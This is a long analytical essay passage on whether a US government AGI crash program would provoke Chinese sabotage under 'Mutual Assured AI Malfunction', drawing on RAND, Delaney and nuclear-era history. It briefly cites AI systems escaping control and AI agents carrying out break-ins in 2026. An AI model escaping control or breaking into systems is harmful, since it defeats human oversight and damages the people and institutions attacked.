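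The tree gives no probabilities, so "typical" can only refer to how many branches end badly, not how likely they are. It also starts with a project that already exists. The branch in which the project achieves little comes closest to addressing the effect of calls alone, because there Beijing reacts to what the Americans were trying to do. But even in that branch, the Americans have spent years building something.

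As an alternative, the three proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. Under MAIM, rivals threaten preventive sabotage to deter each other from seeking a strategic monopoly. The threats escalate from spying and covert interference to open attack, so that a government can show alarm without immediately starting a war. Above all, the three wanted to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next.

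*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two separate claims about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The first is that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers. The second is that governments should accept this and make it safer by telling each other what would provoke sabotage, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals verify what goes on inside them. Someone could accept the first claim and still think the policy is reckless.

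Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM more to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program than to nuclear retaliation. The saboteur stops the project directly, so the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They hoped MAIM would last for some years, until governments could agree on something more stable.

### Whether the prize is decisive

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divided the argument into three premises and estimated how likely each was. The first, which he put at about 70%, is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything comparable. He meant a loss large enough to bring down the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power.

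Much of the argument depends on how far a small lead can grow. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could pull decisively ahead when they were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a few months could be enough if the leader used them to begin a recursion. They pointed out that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI expected AI systems to speed up AI research, and argued that no government could base its security on the hope that both were wrong.

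Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to dominance. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents the case that AI could remove this obstacle by helping one side destroy the other's arsenal in a first strike. Delaney doubted that an early superintelligence could do this. Governments can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed even a small part of the arsenal could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. AI might also help a country hide its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the analyst Edward Geist's view that AI could improve military deception and become a "fog of war machine", which would leave nuclear deterrence intact.

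In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, objected to the idea of a leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Scientists will still have to validate discoveries, and factories will still have to make things. If so, there would be no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest. He predicted a series of separate dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and systems that escape control. The break-ins by AI agents that alarmed Washington in 2026 fit that prediction, though they don't rule out a leap later.

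The doubts are stronger for AGI, which the commission had asked Congress to fund. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes assumed that AGI was imminent or had already arrived and asked how it would affect the rivalry. He concluded that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The owner would have to find valuable tasks that AGI did more cheaply than the alternatives, then turn the results into wealth and influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable. AGI could shift power through economic growth, control of information, new weapons, an accident, or political upheaval, but Stokes saw limits to each. A country that expected its rival to gain a richer economy and better drones would have reason to compete, but much less reason to risk a war.

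But Chinese leaders would act on what they believed about AGI, and they might believe the Americans who called it decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the incentive for preventive war depends on this belief. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Mazarr accepted that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but in early 2026 he thought that neither government yet seemed to expect a sudden and decisive shift. If he was right, the motive for sabotage was still mostly hypothetical more than a year after the commission's report.

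### What a rival could see

Satellite photos of a data center can't show how capable the AI systems inside are. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, warned that a government might therefore miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or might mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack.

Mazarr made a similar objection in an earlier essay with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes from the essay.

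Deterrence normally requires a line that both sides can recognize. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, sets out conditions for it to work. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain where it is. MIRI gives the example of Taiwan, where Washington stays vague about how it would respond to an attack, but an attack would be easy to recognize. The automation of AI research has no clearly recognizable start. Delaney noted that the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs so gradually that China never saw a clear reason to intervene.

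Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because a government watching a rival's AI research might not know whether the rival had crossed the line. If an enemy shut down the American power grid, everyone would know, and only the response would be uncertain.

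The argument also depends on how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja said that it would take months or years according to most projections. Delaney pointed out that the argument works only if progress is neither too fast nor too slow, because China would notice too late if it were too fast, and the United States would never gain a decisive lead for China to prevent if it were too slow.

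Not knowing what AGI would do might make the pressure for a preventive attack especially strong, but leaders may also hesitate to take great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Both possibilities appear in the abstract of *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper that an Argentine defense university posted and attributed to RAND.

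Hendrycks and Khoja conceded that threatening sabotage over a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not usefully shape a rival's expectations. The commission had defined its goal so loosely that a Chinese planner could not have told from the recommendation when the program would become dangerous, or whether the Americans would count some earlier stage as success.

Secrecy would make this worse. Harris and Harris wanted to first shut Chinese intelligence out of the laboratories, which is sensible for a country that wants to keep a lead. Under MAIM, though, shutting rivals out removes the visibility that is supposed to keep them calm, and Hendrycks and Khoja warned that an opaque and heavily fortified race would invite panic. Delaney concluded that people who want MAIM to work should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity. Few American officials would defend weaker security in public, especially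 after spending billions on a national project.

### Whether an attack would succeed, and at what price

Delaney's second premise is that China, if it expected to lose its power, would attack American AI and delay it by at least six months. He put the probability at about 60%. He thought the likelihood of an attack fell steeply as the methods became more violent. Cyberattacks between the two countries are already common, but a missile strike on American soil would be far outside anything they have done.

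The critics disagree about whether sabotage could cause such a delay partly because they imagine different targets. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller thought the threat was not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. That would be a serious difficulty for anyone trying to destroy an industry, but Hendrycks and Khoja were thinking of disrupting a particular project, which is much easier if it depends on a few enormous data centers. Delaney added that even if the machines kept running, suspected tampering might lead the armed forces to stop trusting the models. The United States could, however, make sabotage harder by moving to fortified sites or spreading its training over many places.

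The design of a crash program would therefore affect how tempting a target it was. A single secret compound, which people tend to picture when they hear "Manhattan Project", would be the easiest to attack. The commission described contracts with several companies, which would leave the work spread across many sites that also serve ordinary customers. Attacking those sites would do more damage to civilian life and probably provoke a stronger reaction.

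Fear of that reaction is the best reason to doubt that China would go beyond covert methods. No two nuclear powers have fought a major war with each other, and Delaney noted that the United States could make an attack look even riskier by publicly committing to retaliate. But a government that expects to lose its independence may accept risks it would otherwise reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the choice to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war, and suggests that leaders would be most likely to take such a risk if they could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

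In a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identified what creates pressure for preventive military action and applied their analysis to three scenarios. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state was relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The abstract of a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same findings.

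These findings count against the prediction that a program would provoke a Chinese military strike. They are weaker evidence against covert sabotage, because a state can damage a rival's computers without starting a war. They also suggest that critics of a crash program may be focusing on the wrong country. If the United States reached AGI first, it might be tempted to attack China to stop it from catching up. Harris and Harris had already proposed that an American project should disrupt its rivals, so Chinese readers could foresee this possibility without RAND's analysis.

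Even a threat that China could carry out might not deter the United States. Rehman and his colleagues argued that a country that gives up a program ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 10 to the government, an attempt costs 1, and there is an 80% chance that a rival wrecks the program. The expected value of trying is 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1, compared with 0 for holding back. The threat would deter the government only if sabotage also did more than 1.25 in damage beyond the loss of the program.

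Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that a determined government might go ahead despite the threat of sabotage. They argued that the threat would still be useful, because the government would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the research methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know what it wanted. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it is more modest than the original claim that no power would dare seek a monopoly.

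Delaney's last premise, which he also gave a probability of about 60%, is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He reasoned that the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China might agree to restrain its own AI in return. But American leaders might see backing down as weak, or think China was bluffing.

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The product of the first two, 42%, is more relevant to whether a crash program invites sabotage, because it is the chance that China both expects ruin and does serious damage. In two-fifths of those cases, or about 17% of all cases, the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and they assume that the United States is heading for superintelligence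 alone. Given these estimates, though, someone can doubt that MAIM would keep the peace and still regard sabotage as a serious danger.

### Why a government project would be worse than a company's

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way. This is a problem for their case against a national project, because every premise of that case applies to the companies too. A superintelligence that escaped from a private company would be as dangerous to China as one that escaped from a government laboratory. If the company kept control of the system, Washington could order it to hand the system over. China therefore already has a reason to sabotage the companies.

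A state program could still increase the danger by bringing more money and priority access to chips, which would shorten the time China had to respond. It would also make clear what the technology was for. A company can plausibly say that it wants to sell software, and its owners would lose a great deal in a war with China. A government that spends public money to get superintelligence before its main rival would find it harder to deny that it wants power over that rival. Chinese leaders might therefore have a stronger motive to sabotage a state program, but they might also fear the consequences more, because attacking a government's project is more obviously an attack on the country.

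How much the program added would depend on how far the companies had already gone. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of papers by outside experts that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, starts from the expectation that the race will intensify as AGI comes closer. If so, a program begun when AGI looked distant might shock Beijing, while one begun after companies had automated much of their research might seem to Beijing to change little.

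A government could also reassure China in ways that a company can't. Only Washington could agree to inspections on behalf of the United States, or promise to stop at a certain point if China did the same. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make such arrangements, and an administration with no authority over the laboratories would struggle to honor them. The argument is therefore much stronger against a secret program aimed at monopoly than against a public one that other countries could check. None of the Americans calling for a crash program had proposed the second kind.

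### Whether advocating sabotage is itself a threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, three prominent Americans publicly discussed when countries would attack each other's AI projects. Their reasoning applied to attacks by either the United States or China. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay introducing the paper, they asked readers to imagine that China had overtaken the American laboratories and was close to building AI that improves itself, and to consider how the United States might reasonably respond. Chinese readers could take this as neutral strategic reasoning or as notice that Americans were thinking about sabotaging China's AI projects.

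Rehman and his colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that Rehman's group had mistaken self-defense for aggression, and that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war. Their reply has the same weakness that Jervis found in the British view of the Royal Navy. An American who prepares to sabotage a Chinese project may sincerely want only to preserve the balance of power, but the preparations will look the same to Beijing whether he is sincere or not.

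Threatening sabotage differs from calling for a crash program because the threat is conditional. China can avoid the attack by not seeking a monopoly, whereas the commission's recommendation offered China nothing in return for restraint. But a conditional threat reassures a country only if the country knows what would trigger an attack. There is no agreed line between ordinary progress and a bid for monopoly, so Chinese officials might fear that almost any success would trigger one.

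Other Americans have since discussed attacks more openly. CNAS recommended that American officials rehearse when and how they might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Stokes wrote that if China came close to AGI first, Washington should consider even military strikes on the data centers behind it, including before China had finished. He had argued in the same report that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, so a government evidently doesn't have to be sure of that advantage before it plans an attack. Strikes on data centers also have a precedent, since Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, although it was already in conflict with the United States.

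Mazarr would rather have the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also wants the United States to hide, disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure until an attack would be pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. Such hardening is nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which vulnerability keeps the peace and heavy fortification looks like preparation for a breakout. Both positions have merit, because stronger defenses make an attack less likely to succeed but also remove a reason for their owner to hold back.

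### What a call adds

These arguments are mainly about programs rather than calls for them. Hendrycks and Khoja noted that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and that military hackers prepare attacks on a rival's technology even when the stakes are low. China would have been doing both before the November 2024 recommendation to Congress, so the recommendation could not have made much difference to either.

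It could have affected what Chinese leaders believed. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, saw an awkward problem in the RAND study of preventive attack. A race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so experts who tell policymakers how much it could change the world may also be raising the odds of an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this complacency may prevent a preventive war but also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control. A call for a crash program works against that complacency, and so does a paper that warns against one, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may have contributed to the danger they described.

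Delaney's figures give a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the commission's call raised the chance that China expects ruin from 70% to 80%, which would be a large change for one document to cause. The chance of serious sabotage would rise from 42% to 48%, but only if the United States went on to seek superintelligence alone. Part of that increase would be temporary, because Delaney chose 70% on the assumption that China's awareness would grow anyway as AI improved.

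A call's emphasis may matter more than how many people hear it. Delaney advised those who hope that MAIM will restrain both countries to make China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence. The commission told foreign readers that the first country to get there would gain a great deal, but its two measures did not address what would happen if nobody could control the result, the one danger that would give Chinese and American leaders the same reason to stop.

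## What happened in the nuclear and missile races

Delaney's percentages are guesses about a contest that hasn't happened yet. For the nuclear and missile races, historians have read enough of the records to have a fair idea of why governments started or enlarged their weapons programs. A government might react to what a rival said, what it hid, what spies learned about it, or what it had proved it could do. None of these races began with anything quite like the commission's recommendation, but they give some idea of how much rivals' statements have mattered compared with the other three causes.

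### Fear of a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938, and physicists in other countries soon learned of it. Refugee scientists feared a German bomb because of the published science and what they knew of the regime and their former colleagues' ability, even though no German leader had publicly called for one.

This fear motivated the British and Americans, but they committed themselves only once a bomb looked feasible. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium rather than tons. The historian David Holloway described what followed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The British government set up the MAUD committee, a group of physicists, to check the calculation. In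 July 1941 the committee reported that about 25 pounds of uranium would be enough and the work would take two or three years. Churchill decided to go ahead. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, briefed Roosevelt that October, and the president told him to explore the idea.

The Germans, meanwhile, had barely started. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the scientists weren't serious. Holloway had seen one estimate that put the whole German project at about 1,000 people. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Heisenberg later complained that Germans had shown little "public interest" in atomic physics before the war, meaning that the government had not funded it.

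Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg knew how little uranium a bomb needed. Thomas Powers argues that he knew and hid it from the Nazis. Others think he never worked it out, and Peierls, his former assistant, attributed this to bad arithmetic. Holloway mentioned a third possibility, that Heisenberg wasn't eager for a bomb and so never tried to find out what it would take.

In late 1944, American investigators who followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos that December, was the only scientist to quit for that reason. The Diff's *Longreads open thread* summarizes an engineering history by Brian Potter, who thinks the race with Germany explains the project's early speed. Later, its leaders wanted to shorten the war against Japan and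 didn't want to have spent unprecedented sums on something that contributed nothing to victory. Historians dispute how much each motive mattered and whether some officials also hoped to impress Moscow.

The Manhattan Project was therefore a response to a rival, Nazi Germany, that had announced nothing and was doing very little. The Americans and British assumed the worst about a secretive enemy, much as Kuiken advised his colleagues to do about China. Their assumption was reasonable in 1941, but it was wrong, and they continued the program after they found that out.

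### The Soviet bomb

Soviet physicists were interested in a bomb before they knew of any foreign project. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used a method Peierls had published to calculate that an explosive chain reaction would take about 10 kilograms of uranium. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the government to organize military work on atomic energy, but leading scientists in Moscow were skeptical. The German invasion in June stopped almost all nuclear research.

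Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, wanted to resume nuclear research. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States was hiding a nuclear project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own.

But Stalin's government already had better information than Flerov did. John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviets, almost certainly supplied the MAUD report, which reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching Moscow, a bomb was years away, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, doubted that Flerov's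 letter made a difference on its own. More intelligence arrived in 1942, including some about German work, and on 28 September Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

The project that resulted was small. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led it, saw the British material that autumn and told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had believed. Two years later he was still asking for proper support. In *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, Kurchatov (1944) told Beria that the foreign effort was on a scale never before seen in world science, while the situation at home "remains completely unsatisfactory". In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimated that the whole project had employed about 1,000 people or fewer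 early that year.

The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin set up a special committee on the bomb, and the work became what Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* calls a "high-priority industrial effort". In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, many of them mining uranium in East Germany.

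Holloway (1994), in *Stalin and the bomb*, dates the Soviet crash program to Hiroshima. Stalin had known about the Anglo-American project for years, and in June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Yet Stalin put the Soviet project ahead of everything else only after the bomb was used, within two weeks of Hiroshima. That timing is hard to explain unless the bombing prompted his decision.

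The end of the war may also explain why the Soviet bomb program expanded in August 1945, because Stalin could now spare people he had needed against Germany. But Germany had surrendered in May, and Kurchatov and Beria asked for only a modest expansion that month. The delay until August is decent evidence that Hiroshima mattered more than spare capacity, but it isn't proof, because the Soviet army was then moving half a million troops east to fight Japan.

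There is also a dispute about who first interested Stalin in the bomb. A critical review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Beria with directing atomic espionage and alerting Stalin to the British and American plans in early 1942. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, also attributes the Kremlin's interest to intelligence about those plans. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that America had a bomb of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet memoirists recalled Stalin saying afterwards that his own project would have to speed up. If they were right, Truman's words and a successful American test prompted the decision to speed up, a few weeks before Hiroshima.

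Some scientists, including Niels Bohr, thought that telling Stalin about the bomb early might have prevented a race. Holloway agreed when he began his book but had changed his mind by the end. He told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, although candor might have left less bitterness. Stalin feared that Washington would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, though he didn't expect the United States to attack soon. He also suspected that American proposals for international control were a way to keep that monopoly forever. A Chinese leader might fear American superintelligence for the same reason, even without expecting a war, and would then be equally suspicious of an American offer to manage it jointly.

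The United States also responded to proof that a rival had a working weapon. The Soviet test came much earlier than American officials had expected, and on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed, although the government's own scientific advisers had opposed it. According to Physics Today, supporters of the weapon won by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead.

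### Khrushchev's missile boasts

The American missile build-up of the early 1960s is the best example of a rival responding mainly to words. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and announced it within days. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, exaggerated his country's missile strength for the next four years. In November 1959 he claimed that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year, and he liked to say that his country was turning out rockets like sausages.

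In fact it had very few. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, took many hours to prepare for launch, and needed an expensive launch site, so Khrushchev deployed only a handful and waited for a better model. American intelligence agencies took years to find this out:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
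| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual force, September 1961 | About 4 launchers, not counting test pads |

The boasts worked because Sputnik was a real achievement, with a signal that anyone with a radio could pick up, and nobody in the West could visit the Soviet factories to check the rest. American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the country from 1956. The pictures made President Eisenhower doubt that the United States was behind, but he couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" one of his main themes in his rise to the presidency. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the CIA did.

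The American missile program predated the boasts and Sputnik, which could only enlarge it and speed it up. Eisenhower had made the ICBM a top national priority in 1955, and the Navy began work on Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch underwater, the following year. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman, a missile cheap enough to build in large numbers. By 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

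How much of that Khrushchev caused is disputed, because Kennedy's officials knew early on that he was bluffing. Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, or that any gap favored the United States. New satellite photographs settled the question by September, but the government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In his history of the Kennedy missile program, the political scientist Desmond Ball attributed the total largely to bargaining among the White House, Congress and the Air Force. Others put more weight on the Berlin crisis of 1961. Ball's explanation still leaves a role for Khrushchev's boasts, since they had helped create the political demand that Kennedy found hard to abandon once in office.

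Khrushchev's boast left him worse off than if he had kept quiet. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was far ahead, and many historians think Soviet weakness was one reason he sent missiles to Cuba the next year. The Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade trying to match the American force his boast had helped produce, and his successors built more than 1,000 ICBMs.

The American response to Khrushchev's missile claims is the best historical evidence that talk can intensify a race, but his claims differed from the commission's recommendation in two ways. He commanded the weapons he described, while the commission had no AGI program under its control. He also claimed that the missiles already existed, so the Americans had to decide whether to prepare for weapons that might be aimed at them. The commission was recommending that Congress fund a program, and Chinese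 analysts could wait to see whether Congress did.

### Reagan's missile shield

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan announced on television that the United States would develop defenses to intercept Soviet missiles. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". SDI is a useful test of what happens when a government announces an ambitious technical program long before it can build anything.

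Physics Today's *The strategic offense initiative* notes that for years most writing about SDI relied on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers are from one official, but his job put him close to any decision to match the American program.

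Soviet leaders immediately denounced the speech and accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike, but they did almost nothing in practice. The commission that oversaw the defense industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with the American initiative. The United States did not formally establish SDI until 1984, and according to Podvig, Soviet estimates did not specifically include its effects until about 1985.

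Soviet officials reacted much faster to hardware. In November 1984, they approved an anti-satellite rocket for a fighter aircraft two weeks after the United States tested a similar weapon for the second time. The designers justified it with the old argument that the Soviet Union must have whatever the Americans had, and didn't need to mention SDI.

The Soviet leadership approved a large response on 15 July 1985, nearly 28 months after Reagan's speech, with one package for ground-based missile defense and another for weapons in space. The program aimed to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multilayered defense, but it did not commit the country to deploying one. Most of the larger projects were older than the speech, although on paper the program looks like a match for SDI in scale. Work on the space laser Skif had begun in 1976, and the government had first approved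 the new Moscow missile defense system in 1978. The space package also included the Mir space station and nearly every Soviet satellite program then under way.

Podvig argues that the defense industry used SDI to get money for things it already wanted to build, despite a finding by a scientific commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Political leaders who thought missile defenses were destabilizing had no alternative to offer until arms talks with the United States gained strength. SDI therefore helped those in Moscow who wanted an arms race, even though few Soviet experts thought the American program would work.

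The Soviet attempt to imitate SDI soon faded. After the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet leaders began to see their own space weapons as an obstacle to an arms agreement. They canceled most of the weapons experiments on a Skif test craft. The craft then failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work on the project had stopped by September.

The Politburo had asked for countermeasures two days after Reykjavik. Engineers proposed missiles that burned out faster or spun to spread a laser's heat, and warheads that could glide and maneuver. They also studied fitting one large missile with eight separate second stages, so that the defense would face many targets early in the flight. Most of this relied on proven technology and was fairly cheap. The government kept the missile changes as contingency plans and deployed none of them at the time, but it did deploy an improved anti-satellite system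 in 1991. Russia tested a gliding warhead from the same effort again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a later American missile defense.

Admirers of SDI say that Reagan forced the Soviet Union to make concessions by confronting it with a technological contest it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has long believed that the program played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig found no sign that SDI brought the Soviets back to arms talks or added much to their military spending. It also did not persuade them to give up on missiles. Podvig (2013) had earlier written that it had "exactly the opposite effect", because the Soviets began several projects to build better missiles.

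This history suggests that a Chinese program matching the commission's proposal could be mostly old projects under a new name, so its announcement date alone wouldn't show that the American call caused it. Even a president's speech took more than two years to produce a large formal response. With the same delay, a Chinese response to the commission's report would come in March 2027.

The Soviets also found that threatening the American system would cost much less than copying it. If China's leaders came to fear a crash program, preventive sabotage might appeal to them for the same reason.

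### Where the analogy with AI fails

The strongest objection to reasoning from these cases is economic. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) discusses his recent Financial Times column, where he denied that the AI race is a rerun of the Manhattan Project. He wrote that "political economy" separates the two, and pointed to fortunes, junk bonds and financial engineering. He also repeated a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

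In the column, Tooze described the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI came out of Silicon Valley after research budgets had moved from government to business. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, and then Wall Street became involved. The people in charge are businessmen with large conflicts of interest, so when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe, others suspect them of protecting their market position.

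The contrast is less sharp for the later nuclear race. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, with much of the money going to contractors who worked to keep Washington alarmed. But those contractors had essentially one customer and would have had to stop if the government had lost interest, whereas AI companies can sell to anyone.

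The causal claim is harder to test for AI because a government could want AI for reasons that have nothing to do with its rival. The Soviet Union had no commercial use for a plutonium bomb, so Stalin's crash program is fairly easy to trace to American actions. Chinese companies would build AI for their customers, and Chinese ministries would support them, even if the commission had never existed. Any effect of American calls would appear only as extra effort or as a shift from commercial products toward superintelligence, and both are harder to see than a new weapons program.

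AI is also being developed much more publicly than the bomb was. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of such a powerful general technology. Kurchatov needed spies to learn what the Americans could do, but a Chinese engineer can read a new American model's test results the day it comes out. China therefore regularly sees demonstrations of what American AI can do. In the Soviet case, demonstrations mattered far more than anything Americans said, so a recommendation to Congress is a weak signal by comparison.

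The same openness could make a secret program easier to detect. If the US government took over the leading laboratories and their releases and papers suddenly stopped, Chinese scientists could conclude, as Flerov did in 1942, that secret work was under way. They would have more reason to think so if they had already read a recommendation that the United States build AGI first.

A single shock like Hiroshima may never come. According to Minval Politika's summary of a Foreign Affairs essay, AI has had no moment comparable to the use of the bomb, when fear turned into political action. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 worried Washington, but they caused no large-scale harm and their significance is still unclear. Chinese leaders are watching many smaller advances rather than responding to one event, as Stalin did in August 1945, and they might expand their effort gradually without ever deciding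 to start a crash program.

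## What experiments and simulation games show

Experiments can test a statement's effect on a small scale by showing it to some people and withholding it from others. Historians can't do this with Reagan's 1983 speech to learn what the Soviet Union would have built without it. Political scientists have run such experiments with the Chinese and American publics, and other researchers have had players act out an AI race. But nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies whether one country calls for a crash program. The closest studies test other kinds of message or have players respond to a program that has already begun.

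### Experiments on the two publics

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published in *World Politics* in 2024. The experiments tested whether ordinary people think as the security dilemma predicts, and whether asking them to consider the other side's perspective would help. Both publics showed signs of security dilemma thinking. Considering the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had expected. Its effect depended on people's existing beliefs, and it could backfire when they felt that the other country threatened their own country's identity or goals.

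One possible explanation is that someone who tries hard to imagine a rival's view may conclude that the rival is hostile. Critics of a crash program often ask Americans to consider how Chinese leaders would see the idea. An American who does so might decide that those leaders are now bound to race, which in a trust dilemma is a reason to race too. Abbe (2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, also cautions against relying on perspective taking to correct misperception between the two countries.

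Bell and Quek tested whether other considerations could reduce how threatened people felt. They prompted respondents to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade ties, nuclear weapons, or the fact that each side fears the other. Scholars have argued that each of these should soften a security dilemma, but none easily changed respondents' sense of threat. In laboratory games based on the same theory, players cooperate less often than the theory predicts, and one side's ability to reassure the other depends heavily on how much they trusted each other beforehand.

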